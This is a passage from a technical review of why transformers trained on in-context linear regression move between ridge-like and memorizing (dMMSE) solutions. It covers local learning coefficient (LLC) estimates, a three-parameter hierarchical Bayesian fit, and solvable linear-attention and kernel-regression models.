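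The coarse resolution of the estimates could also produce a plateau. Suppose a transformer stored each coordinate of each task in its own weight. An error of $\delta$ in one coordinate would affect only sequences from that task, so it would raise the average loss by roughly $\delta^2/M$. With $n\beta = 30$, the sampler would allow errors with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{M/60}$, which is about 0.7 for 32 tasks and 1.5 for 128. The coordinates themselves have a standard deviation of 1. Beyond about 60 tasks, the sampler could therefore replace a stored coordinate with almost any typical value without raising the loss much, so further tasks would add little to the estimate. Real transformers probably store tasks less neatly, and nobody has tested this explanation. Repeating the estimates at a higher $n\beta$ could test it.

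The plateau is consistent with the predicted order of the solutions. If the LLC gap stays constant while the loss gap shrinks, the posterior still switches from ridge to dMMSE later as $M$ grows. But the critical times would then rise only because the loss gap shrinks, at least above 32 tasks, and the measurements would not support the idea that growing complexity also delays the departure from ridge.

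The LLC of dMMSE is unknown when the number of tasks $M$ is above the threshold, because transformers trained on that many tasks never reach dMMSE. The theory's claim that dMMSE is much more complex than ridge at high $M$ therefore remains an extrapolation.

### Stages of training with unlimited tasks

End-of-training estimates compare different transformers, so testing whether complexity rises as a single transformer moves away from ridge requires tracking the LLC throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues had already done this for a transformer trained with unlimited tasks. Because that transformer had no finite set of tasks to memorize, their results show how the LLC changes without competition between ridge and dMMSE.

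Their main regression transformer has two layers and 51,717 parameters. They trained it for 500,000 steps, each with 256 new sequences of eight examples in four dimensions. They estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. They identified five stages but found no significant change in behaviour during the last one.

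| Steps | Estimated LLC | Change in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Rises | Learns to predict about zero for every input |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many internal weights shrink to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | Falls | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |

With no examples in the context, ridge also predicts zero, while dMMSE predicts using the average of the training tasks. Hoogland and colleagues trained a similar family of transformers on finite sets of tasks, and early in training their predictions were closer to those given by that average than to zero. So the specific training tasks affect the transformer's predictions even before it uses the context.

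Early in the second stage, the transformer's predictions improve at early positions in the sequence but temporarily get worse at late ones. The benefit from additional late examples has stabilized by about step 23,000, while predictions at early positions keep improving until the end of training.

During the third and fourth stages, the transformer keeps improving on typical sequences while its LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues trace part of the fall to what they call collapse. Before the transformer reads out its prediction, a normalization layer multiplies each of 64 internal signals by a learned weight. Many of these weights go to zero, so the prediction depends on only a few signals. Later weights that act on the zeroed signals then have little or no effect on the output, which lowers the LLC. In similar changes elsewhere in the network, the embeddings of inputs and targets come to share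 the same dimensions, and some attention heads come to attend to the same positions whatever the sequence contains.

The collapse happened without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. All five stages appeared in each of five runs with different random seeds. Standard measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries between stages, so the LLC detects changes that these measures miss. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that collapse causes the fall in the LLC, because their argument strictly requires weights of exactly zero and other changes in the network may contribute.

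The late fall in the LLC also does not fit easily with the Bayesian theory, in which solutions usually progress from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. At equal loss the free energy favours a lower LLC, but an ideal posterior would then have favoured the simpler weights from the start.

### Complexity during transient ridge

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training for all their values of $M$. Except at very small $M$, every run has an early plateau, which may correspond to the stage in which the transformer ignores its context. All the runs also show a late decline, possibly the same collapse. At high $M$, the LLC curve follows that of the $M = \infty$ transformer for the rest of training.

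For some of the lower intermediate values of $M$, the LLC spikes around the critical time, when the transformer begins to move away from ridge. This is expected if a more complex solution replaces a simple one. It is more direct evidence for the theory than the end-of-training comparison because it comes from within a single run.

For higher intermediate values, the spike is weaker or absent. The LLC stays above the $M = \infty$ curve and ends above it, but nothing in the curve clearly marks a transition from ridge to dMMSE. In these runs the critical time falls close to or within the late decline, so a rise caused by memorization could be hidden by a simultaneous fall caused by collapse. Carroll and colleagues propose finding a way to prevent the collapse and repeating the measurement. Until someone does so, the theory has support within individual runs for only part of the range in which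 transient ridge occurs. (The same timing has led them to suggest that collapse may help to keep some transformers at ridge.)

A further weakness of these estimates is that most checkpoints are not at the local minima for which the LLC is defined. The formula still gives a number for any weights, and Hoogland and colleagues found it stable throughout training when the spring was strong enough. This surprised them, because one would expect the chains to move toward lower loss. Chen and Murfet suggest that the sampler may respond only to the main patterns in the data, in which case the weights can be close to a minimum of the loss for those patterns without being a minimum of the full loss. The estimates would then be meaningful, but only as measurements of a simplified problem.

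### Which solutions steer training

The end-of-training comparison assumes that the weights transformers end up with are also the ones that influenced them earlier in training. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. A transformer might first approach an early version of ridge, then move toward an early version of dMMSE, and reach its final weights only after further internal changes. Nobody has a way to isolate those intermediate solutions and measure their LLC.

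The late decline makes this a practical concern. The ridge value in the end-of-training comparison comes from weights after 150,000 steps, but the transformer trained on 16 tasks is closest to ridge at step 2,570. Two sets of weights can make nearly the same predictions and have different LLCs, so the final value may be too high or too low for the ridge-like solution that this transformer passes through. The measurements also use a different training loss for each solution, one for $M$ tasks and one for unlimited tasks, while the theory compares both solutions under the same loss.

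It is also uncertain how closely the transformers implement the two predictors. Carroll and colleagues compared the transformers with the predictors mainly on sequences from the training distribution, and a transformer that makes similar predictions there may not use the same algorithm on every input. They suggest examining the internal mechanisms to find out which solutions the transformers contain.

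Turnbull and Simon question whether ridge and dMMSE are separate competing solutions. In their account, ridge is approximately a low-degree truncation of dMMSE: it keeps the simpler terms of the memorizing function and drops the more complicated ones. A transformer still learning dMMSE would then look like ridge because it has not yet learned the remaining terms, and transient ridge would be a form of underfitting. This would also explain why a network trained only on a finite set of tasks generalizes at all. The spikes in the LLC could fit either account, since learning additional terms could raise a transformer's complexity just as moving to a separate solution would.

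## A three-parameter model fitted to transformer predictions

The LLC theory gives the order in which ridge and dMMSE appear, but not what a transformer will predict at a given training step. Wurgaft and colleagues model these predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing and the general predictor. They calculate the weight from the number of training steps $N$ and the number of training tasks $M$, without examining the network's internals.

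The approach comes from rational analysis, a cognitive science framework introduced by John R. Anderson. Rational analysis explains a learner's behaviour as the best possible adaptation to its environment, given its goal and limits. For a transformer, the environment is the training data and the goal is a low training loss. For the limits, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that neural networks learn inefficiently from data and favour simple solutions.

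### Two levels of inference

For a context $S$, the model predicts

$$f(S) = p\, f_{\text{mem}}(S) + (1-p)\, f_{\text{gen}}(S), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

where $f_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorizing predictor, $f_{\text{gen}}$ is the general one, and $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing. At $\eta = 0$ the two predictors count equally, and at $\eta = 5$ the memorizing predictor has more than 99% of the weight.

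The model is hierarchical Bayesian because it uses Bayes' theorem at two levels. At the lower level, each predictor weighs possible tasks by how well they fit the context. At the upper level, a posterior weighs the two predictors by how well they fit the training data and how simple they are. This posterior changes during training, while the two predictors stay the same.

### Deriving the log-odds

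By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The simplicity assumption supplies the prior. It gives a predictor $Q$ a prior probability proportional to

$$2^{-K(Q)^\beta},$$

where $K(Q)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $Q$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. (In this section $K$ always means program length, not the number of examples in a sequence.) With $\beta = 1$ this is a standard prior from algorithmic information theory, in which every extra bit halves the probability. The exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

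The likelihood depends on how much the network has learned from its data. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every sample fully, so after $N$ samples with average loss $L_Q$ the log-likelihood of $Q$ would be $-N L_Q$. Wurgaft and colleagues replace $N$ with a smaller effective number, $N_{\text{eff}}$. They assume that a network's loss falls as a power of training time,

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

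as it does in many large networks. Adding up the excess loss over the first $N$ steps gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha}.$$

They divide this sum by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one step and collect the constants in a factor $\gamma$, which gives $N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

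The log-posterior of each predictor is then $-N_{\text{eff}} L_Q - K(Q)^\beta \log 2$, up to a shared constant. Subtracting the general predictor's value from the memorizing predictor's gives

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M)^\beta .$$

Here $\Delta L(M)$ is the extra loss of the general predictor on the training tasks. The complexity term is shorthand for $\log 2 \cdot (K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta)$, where each $K$ is raised to the power $\beta$ before subtracting.

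One step of this derivation is loose. Wurgaft and colleagues use $L_Q$, the loss of the predictor under consideration, as the loss removed by an ideal learner, but then use the same $\gamma$ for both predictors. If each predictor had its own $\gamma$, the product $N_{\text{eff}} L_Q$ would be the same for both, and the loss gap would disappear from the formula. The formula is therefore more a plausible functional form than a strict consequence of the two assumptions.

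The formula accounts for both orderings. At the start of training the loss term is small, so the simpler, general predictor gets most of the weight. As $N$ grows, the loss term overtakes the complexity term and the weight shifts to the memorizing predictor. With $N$ fixed, adding tasks lengthens the memorizing program and shrinks the loss gap, and both changes favour the general predictor.

### Compression as a stand-in for program length

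No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but any compressed version of a program gives an upper bound on it. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues bundle the Python code with the data it needs. Unlike the code for ridge, the code for dMMSE needs a table of all $M$ task vectors. They remove comments and unnecessary white space, replace the numbers in the table with successive differences, and compress the bundle with four standard programs. Their estimate is the smallest compressed size, in bits.

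Randomly drawn vectors hardly compress, so the estimate for dMMSE grows roughly in proportion to $M$. If each coordinate takes 32 bits, 4 tasks in 8 dimensions take about 1,000 bits and 4,096 tasks take about a million. The prior odds against dMMSE at 4,096 tasks would then be about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and about $2^{1{,}000}$ to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$.

The estimate leaves out shared software libraries, because both predictors use the same basic operations. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that some of these operations may be easier for a transformer than others, a difference that compressed file size does not reflect.

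### Three families of tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on regression and two other problems, each with a finite set of $M$ training tasks.

In the urn problem, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball. The transformer takes a sequence of draws and predicts the next one. The memorizing predictor averages the proportions of the $M$ training urns, weighting each urn by how well it fits the draws so far. The general predictor counts the draws of each type, adds one to every count, and converts the counts to proportions.

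In the classification problem, the training set has $M$ items with binary labels. A sequence contains noisy copies of some items with their labels and ends with another noisy copy of one of them. The transformer must predict the label of this last copy. The memorizing predictor compares it with all $M$ stored items and ignores the rest of the sequence. The general predictor compares it with the other items in the sequence and copies the label of the best match.

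Each experiment consists of 11 training runs, with $M$ between 4 and 4,096. The transformers have 64-dimensional embeddings and one attention head per layer, and most train for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. A regression run uses 12.8 million sequences, a tenth of the standard amount in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. The 11 runs make up one map of behaviour over $N$ and $M$, and Wurgaft and colleagues produced 72 such maps with different context lengths, dimensions and network widths.

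### How well the model fits

For each map, they chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to bring the weighted average as close as possible to the transformer's predictions on sequences from the training tasks. They fitted on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $M$ and tested on the rest. The loss gap and the program lengths come from the two predictors alone, so only the three parameters depend on the trained networks.

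| Problem | Match with the transformer's predictions (mean over maps) | Correlation between $p$ and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The $R^2$ for regression is limited evidence for the model. On training tasks, dMMSE and ridge make nearly the same predictions in long contexts, so almost any average of the two would fit well at late positions. The correlation with relative distance is more informative because relative distance is scaled by the gap between the two predictors. But this correlation is not independent evidence, because it is computed from the same predictions used to fit the parameters.

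The small number of parameters is a better argument for the model. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also describes a transformer as a mixture of predictors, but it fits the mixture separately for every combination of $N$ and $M$. That would take more than 900 parameters on many of these maps, and the result could not be used to predict combinations outside the fit.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that removing any of the three parameters makes the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, the model memorizes much faster than the transformer does. Without $\beta$, the model penalizes complexity far too heavily.

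The model does not apply to the start of training. At $N = 0$ it gives nearly all the weight to the general predictor whenever that predictor is simpler, even though an untrained network cannot do ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore leave out early checkpoints, where no mixture of the two predictors matches the network's predictions well. They set the cut-off by a rule of thumb, which is stricter for regression than for the other problems.

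The complexity measure failed in three classification experiments with 16-dimensional items. In these experiments, transformers trained on few items behaved almost exactly like the memorizing predictor, although its loss was hardly lower than the general predictor's. The model can explain this only if storing a few items is much simpler than copying a label from the context, but the two compressed programs were about equally long. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the general predictor's code size by 5 for these experiments. This improved the fit, but it is in effect a fourth parameter, and the model still gave memorization too little weight at some low values of $M$.

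### Wider networks memorize more

Each transformer layer contains a feedforward network (an MLP) that processes every position separately. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened these networks, the transformers memorized at larger values of $M$. The fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, which they interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger models.

This fits the earlier findings on model size, but the framework does not predict the effect of width. The program lengths are the same for every network, so width can affect the fit only through the free parameters. The exponential trend in $\beta$ is empirical and still unexplained.

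### The switching time

The weights of the two predictors are equal when $\eta = 0$. Solving for $N$ gives the switching time

$$N^*(M) = \left( \frac{\Delta K(M)^\beta}{\gamma\, \Delta L(M)} \right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so halving the loss gap doubles the fraction in brackets and quadruples the switching time. But in the LLC formula, halving the gap slightly more than doubles the sample size at the switch.

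Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and the complexity term is 10. The weight of the memorizing predictor then develops as follows.

| Steps ($N$) | Weight with a loss gap of 0.1 | Weight with a loss gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 22,500 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 40,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The change is gradual. With the larger gap, the odds go from about 150 to 1 against memorizing at step 2,500 to 150 to 1 in favour at step 22,500. In the earlier LLC example, the same change took about 2% of the samples. Most of the difference comes from the complexity term, which is 10 here and 545 in the LLC example. Fitting a small $\beta$ can keep this term small enough to match the slow change in real transformers.

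The switching time comes later than the critical time because the transformer is already halfway from ridge to dMMSE when it switches. The formula predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $M$. This does not contradict the $M^{0.47}$ fit of Raventós and colleagues, which is for the critical time.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the predicted growth on the urn problem. Their standard runs were too short for the larger task sets, so they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, and gradually lowered the learning rate. The switching time grew faster than $M$, as predicted, but the last two switches came later than predicted because memorization slowed late in training. These long runs are a harder test than the held-out 20%, which came from the same runs as the data used for fitting.

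Two other predictions are that the relative distance should follow an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that behaviour should change fastest near the boundary between the two regions of the map. Both held in the urn problem, but the check of the second is weak because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the rates of change from logistic curves they had already fitted.

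Under the formula, the weight of the memorizing predictor should eventually reach 1, but in those curves it levelled off below 1 for many transformers trained at a constant learning rate. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some of them closer to the predicted curve. The effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it appeared when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps but largely disappeared when the rise was spread over the first 5,000.

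### Program length compared with the LLC

Carroll and colleagues also explain transient ridge by a trade-off between loss and complexity, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that the two formulas for the odds look similar. They differ in what they measure and how much they predict.

| | Program length | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| What has a complexity | A predictor, written as code and data | A set of weights in a particular network |
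| How to estimate it | Compress the code and data | Sample weights near a trained checkpoint |
| Growth of the evidence | In proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ | In proportion to the number of samples |
| Fitted to the transformer's predictions | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | Nothing |
| What the theory predicts | The transformer's outputs, after fitting | The order of the solutions, and later critical times at larger $M$ |

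Program length can be computed for dMMSE at every $M$, including values above the task-diversity threshold, where the LLC of dMMSE is unknown, but it ignores the network. The estimated LLC of memorizing transformers stopped rising above 32 tasks, while the compressed table keeps growing, and nobody knows which better reflects how complex dMMSE is for a transformer to implement.

Neither account predicted the threshold or transient ridge in advance. The LLC measurements could have contradicted the theory of Carroll and colleagues without any fitting, but they test only which of two numbers is larger. The three-parameter model makes far more detailed predictions, but only after it is fitted to data from the transformers it describes.

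### What a fitted mixture leaves unexplained

A close fit shows that the transformer's outputs lie near a mixture of dMMSE and ridge, and that the proportions change in a regular way, but not why gradient descent produces this mixture. The power law and the preference for short programs are assumptions of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues say they do not explain how training implements the trade-off or how the network weighs the two solutions.

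Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call the framework phenomenological and derive the switch in the urn problem without fitted parameters. Turnbull and Simon contrast the framework with their own theory, which treats ridge as an incomplete version of dMMSE and does not involve fitting curves to training runs.

An experiment by Turnbull and Simon also challenges program length as the measure of complexity. They trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. On an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge and then began to memorize. Memorization began later when the excess kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its original value, and it did not begin during the run when the excess kurtosis was zero. A table of 256 vectors takes up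 about the same space in each case, so its length cannot explain the delay. A smaller loss gap could in principle explain it, but Turnbull and Simon report only slight differences between the dMMSE predictors for the three sets.

Another problem is that the weight $p$ depends on $N$ and $M$ but not on the context. A full Bayesian average would also use the context as evidence, so if the examples fitted none of the training tasks, the weight would shift towards ridge regression, even late in training. Yan and colleagues reported behaviour of this kind in small transformers. The fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, where ignoring the context matters least, and Wurgaft and colleagues call new tasks an important extension.

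Wurgaft and colleagues list two more limits. Program length is a crude measure of difficulty for a transformer, and they suggest that measures such as the LLC could improve on it. They also chose problems in which two predictors describe most of the behaviour. For Markov chains, sequences in which each element depends on the one before, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses four reference predictors, two memorizing and two general. With few training chains, the transformer briefly matches the cruder memorizing predictor before it reaches the better one. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their framework to extend to such cases but did not test it on them.

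### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

Three groups apply the word "Bayesian" to different things. Raventós and colleagues call transformers' behaviour above the task-diversity threshold non-Bayesian, Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, and Carroll and colleagues use Bayesian theory to explain the course of training.

| Claim | What the probabilities are about | Evidence | Prior |
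|---|---|---|---|
| Inference under the training tasks | Task vectors | The examples in one context | $1/M$ for each training task |
| A posterior over strategies | The memorizing and general predictors | The training data so far | Favours short programs |
| A posterior over weights | All settings of the network's weights | The training data so far | A density over weights |

Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" to mean that the transformer departs from dMMSE, the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the set of training tasks. Ridge is also Bayesian, but with a Gaussian prior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses "Bayesian" in a similar way. It splits a transformer's error into a "Bayes gap", which is the distance from the best predictor, and a remainder that no model can remove. A transformer that implements ridge has a Bayes gap above zero when measured against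 dMMSE.

The same transformer can still be consistent with the claim about strategies. If the prior favours ridge strongly enough and evidence accumulates slowly, a Bayesian learner would also choose ridge for much of training. Wurgaft and colleagues say the right question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This resolves the contradiction in terms, but it also weakens the claim, because a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The claim is informative only because the same formula, with three parameters per map, describes many runs. The levelling-off at a constant learning rate and the need for the factor of 5 both count against the claim.

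The claim about weights concerns how they change during training. It could be true or false whether or not the transformer's answers to individual prompts match those of a Bayesian predictor such as dMMSE.

Even the claim about task vectors is hard to test by comparing predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example in two dimensions. After one observation, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, two different priors lead to the same posterior mean, $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both give an average prediction of zero for the new input $(1, -1)$. But the predicted values are concentrated near zero under one prior and form two separate clusters under the other. Most of the regression experiments measure the squared distance between average predictions, which cannot distinguish these two cases.

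Aswadi and colleagues instead recover the distribution over tasks from the transformer's own outputs. Their transformers predict a probability distribution for each target, not a single number. Starting from a prompt, they draw a new input at random, sample a target from the transformer's distribution, add the pair to the sequence, and repeat. A least-squares fit to the completed sequence gives one task vector. Many runs from the same prompt give samples from the posterior implied by the transformer's predictions, and runs from an empty prompt give samples from the implied prior.

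In 8-dimensional regression with $M = 8$, the recovered prior matched the training tasks. After eight examples from a training task, the recovered posterior closely matched that of the memorizing predictor. Both orderings also appeared in the recovered posteriors, which shifted towards the general predictor's posterior as $M$ grew and temporarily approached it during training at $M = 32$.

On prompts from new tasks at $M = 8$, however, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. The transformer may depart from both kinds of inference there, or the method may fail. The method requires that the order of the generated pairs eventually stop mattering, and a trained transformer need not satisfy this condition. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

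## Solvable models of in-context regression

The three-parameter model assumes a preference for simple predictors and fits the strength of that preference to trained transformers. Other researchers replace the transformer with a simpler learner, mainly linear attention or kernel regression. They can solve the simpler learner's training mathematically to derive which solution appears and when. Linear attention changes from memorizing to generalizing as $M$ grows, but at far smaller values of $M$ than a transformer, and it never learns dMMSE. Kernel regression passes close to ridge before learning dMMSE.

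### Linear attention

Standard attention computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights. Lu and colleagues study a single layer that receives $L$ complete examples and predicts the target of one further input $x_q$. They drop the weights that do not affect the prediction and those that should be zero by symmetry, which leaves

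$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top \left( A \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i + b \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i^2 \right).$$

Training adjusts the $D \times D$ matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, which together have $D(D+1)$ entries. If the inputs have variance 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ is a noisy estimate of the task vector, so the layer can solve new tasks when $A$ is close to the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. It only approximates ridge regression, because it cannot compute the matrix inverse in the ridge formula for each new context.

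The model is solvable because its prediction is linear in the trained weights, so training the layer is a regression problem in which every training sequence is one data point. Lu and colleagues calculate the model's losses in the limit where the dimension, context length, number of tasks and number $n$ of training sequences grow together, with three ratios held constant. The last column gives the values in the standard 8-dimensional runs of Raventós and colleagues.

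| Ratio | Reason for the scaling | Value in the transformer runs |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = L/D$ | Estimating one task takes about $D$ examples | About 2 |
| $\kappa = M/D$ | Estimating the covariance of the tasks takes about $D$ tasks | Up to 131,072 |
| $\tau = n/D^2$ | The layer has about $D^2$ weights | 2 million |

Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with about 100 dimensions agree with the formulas.

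### The transition at $M = D$

With long contexts, plentiful training sequences and no noise, the gap between the layer's out-of-distribution and in-distribution loss is

$$1 - \kappa \ \text{ for } \kappa < 1, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } \kappa > 1,$$

in units of the target's variance. Noise multiplies the first expression by a constant but does not move the transition, which occurs where the number of tasks equals the dimension.

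A short calculation shows why. Take a direction in which the training tasks have variance $s$ around zero. In that direction, the best factor for $A$ to apply to the average of $y_i x_i$ is the covariance of this average with the task, divided by the variance of the average. For inputs of variance 1 and tasks with a mean squared length of $D$, this is

$$\frac{L s}{(L+1)\,s + D + \sigma^2}.$$

If $s = 0$, the factor is zero, because no training task has a component in that direction and anything that appears there is noise. For any positive $s$, the factor tends to 1 as the context grows. In long contexts, the factor therefore depends only on whether the training tasks have any component in that direction. Fewer than $D$ training tasks span only a fraction $\kappa$ of the dimensions, so the layer's prediction omits the remaining fraction $1-\kappa$ of a new task. Once $M$ reaches $D$, randomly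 drawn tasks span the whole space, and the prediction no longer omits any part of it.

In shorter contexts the size of $s$ also matters, so the transition is smooth. For large $\kappa$ the gap then falls in proportion to $1/\kappa$, still much faster than the dMMSE gap falls.

*Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by counting the directions in which training can change the weights. In the limit of infinitely long contexts, training on $M \le D$ tasks can change them in at most $DM$ of $D(D+1)$ independent directions. With 4 tasks in 8 dimensions, 40 of the 72 directions get no gradient, so the weights keep their initial values along those directions however long training lasts.

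A separate transition occurs as the number of training sequences changes. Lu and colleagues train the layer to completion on a fixed set of sequences, and without regularization its error diverges when the number of sequences equals the number of weights ($\tau = 1$). Kim and colleagues trace this divergence to the learned weights, which at that point vary enormously between random training sets. The transformers in the threshold experiments receive new sequences at every step, so this effect has no obvious counterpart there.

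### Why transformers need many more tasks

In 8 dimensions, the behaviour of linear attention changes at 8 tasks. The base transformer still follows dMMSE closely at 64 tasks, and its task-diversity threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

The two transitions concern different kinds of memorization. Linear attention applies the same $A$ and $b$ to every context, so it cannot express dMMSE, which uses exponential weights to pick out the training tasks that fit the context. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, show that in high dimensions the training tasks affect the layer only through their sample covariance. Two sets of tasks with the same sample covariance therefore produce essentially the same layer, even if their dMMSE predictors are completely different. The layer can learn which directions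 its tasks tend to lie in, but it cannot store the individual tasks. A transformer can, and its threshold is the point where more data stops moving it towards storing them.

Letey and colleagues also show that when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others, adding more of them can raise the loss on test tasks that are poorly aligned with the training tasks. In the standard experiment, training and new tasks come from the same distribution, so this problem does not arise.

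The two transitions do depend on dimension in a similar way, since the transformer thresholds are all about 2,048 tasks per dimension. The ratio $M/D$ may therefore be the right variable for transformers too, although their transition occurs at a value about 2,000 times higher.

One experiment seems to contradict this large difference. Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers, with two blocks of standard attention and a feedforward network, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap between the two losses approached zero slightly below $\kappa = 1$, and they suggest that the more powerful architecture needs fewer tasks. But they trained these transformers on a fixed set of only $10D^2$ sequences. In 20 dimensions with 20 tasks, that is 200 sequences per task, whereas a standard run of the base transformer with 64 tasks has 2 million per task. The small transformers probably had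 too little data, and perhaps too little capacity, to learn anything like dMMSE, in which case their transition is of the same kind as that of linear attention.

### Training dynamics of linear attention

Turnbull and Simon argue that linear attention cannot show transient ridge because it cannot express dMMSE, and so cannot move from ridge to dMMSE during training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) looks like a counterexample. It solves the training dynamics exactly and finds that the test loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks.

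Their model is also a single layer of linear attention with one head. Its prediction is linear in $D(D+1)$ weights, so gradient descent with very small steps follows a linear differential equation. Starting from zero, each independent combination of weights reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-\Lambda t}$ of its final value by time $t$, where $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the training loss in that direction.

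The test loss of Bai and Huang's model rises in a run with 10 dimensions, contexts of 100 examples and $M = 10$. Each task occurs in exactly one training sequence, so $M$ is also the size of the training set. The layer has 110 weights to fit 10 targets, and it fits them almost perfectly. The test loss rises because the layer overfits the ten sequences, and it does not improve at any stage of training. In transient ridge, by contrast, the loss on new tasks first falls close to that of ridge. With 100 tasks, the test loss of Bai and Huang's model falls throughout training.

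In this model, the training loss is quadratic in the weights and, with regularization, has a single minimum. There are therefore no separate memorizing and general solutions for training to move between, so the result does not contradict the argument.

### Kernel regression

Turnbull and Simon need a learner that is still solvable but can express dMMSE, so they choose kernel regression. This method compares a new context with every training context using a fixed similarity function, the kernel, and uses these similarities to combine the training targets. It is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, usually infinite, list of features of the context. A kernel machine cannot learn new features, whereas neural networks normally do.

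The theory has four steps.

**Eigenfunctions.** For a given distribution of contexts, every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. They are uncorrelated functions of the context, and any target function is a sum of them with suitable coefficients. After training on $n$ contexts, kernel regression has learned roughly a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \zeta}$$

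of component $i$, where $\zeta$ falls as $n$ grows. Without regularization, these fractions add up to $n$. The machine thus has a budget of one component per training context, and it spends the budget first on components with large eigenvalues.

**Order of learning.** Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that do not change when the whole context vector is rotated. The eigenfunctions of these kernels are approximately polynomials in the entries of the context. Low-degree polynomials have larger eigenvalues, so the kernel machine learns them first.

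**The target.** Given a context, the average target under the training distribution is the dMMSE prediction. Kernel regression therefore fits dMMSE, and with unlimited data it would learn it completely. The coefficient of dMMSE on $\phi_i$ equals the average of $y\,\phi_i$ over the training data, so we can calculate it without the complicated dMMSE formula.

Every component with a nonzero coefficient is linear in the new input $x_q$ and has odd degree. Its coefficient depends on the statistics of the $M$ training tasks.

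| Degree | Typical term | New statistic of the training tasks | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_q$ | Mean | Uses the average training task |
| 3 | $\sum y_i x_i$ combined with $x_q$ | Covariance | Estimates the task from the context |
| 5 | Products of two such sums with $x_q$ | Skewness | Pulls towards the training tasks |
| 7 | Products of three such sums with $x_q$ | Fourth-order statistic (kurtosis) | Pulls towards the training tasks |

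The third-degree term has this degree because it multiplies three entries of the context: a target, an input and the new input. Once the machine has learned the terms up to degree three, its estimate of the task is approximately

$$\hat{w} = \mu + \frac{1}{L+D+1} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - L\mu \right)$$

for inputs of variance 1, where $\mu$ is the mean of the training tasks. When $\mu$ is near zero, this is the same kind of estimate that linear attention makes. It works on new tasks because it contains no information about individual training tasks apart from their mean.

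Transient ridge follows from the order in which the machine adds terms. It first predicts with the average task, then adds the degree-three term and begins to generalize. It then adds terms that distinguish one training task from another, and its predictions on new tasks get worse.

### Why a Gaussian has no higher-order terms

The statistics in the table are cumulants. These are the derivatives at $t = 0$ of the function $\log \mathbb{E}\big(e^{t^\top w}\big)$, where the average runs over the tasks. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. Each later one measures what the moment of that order adds to the lower ones. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the function is

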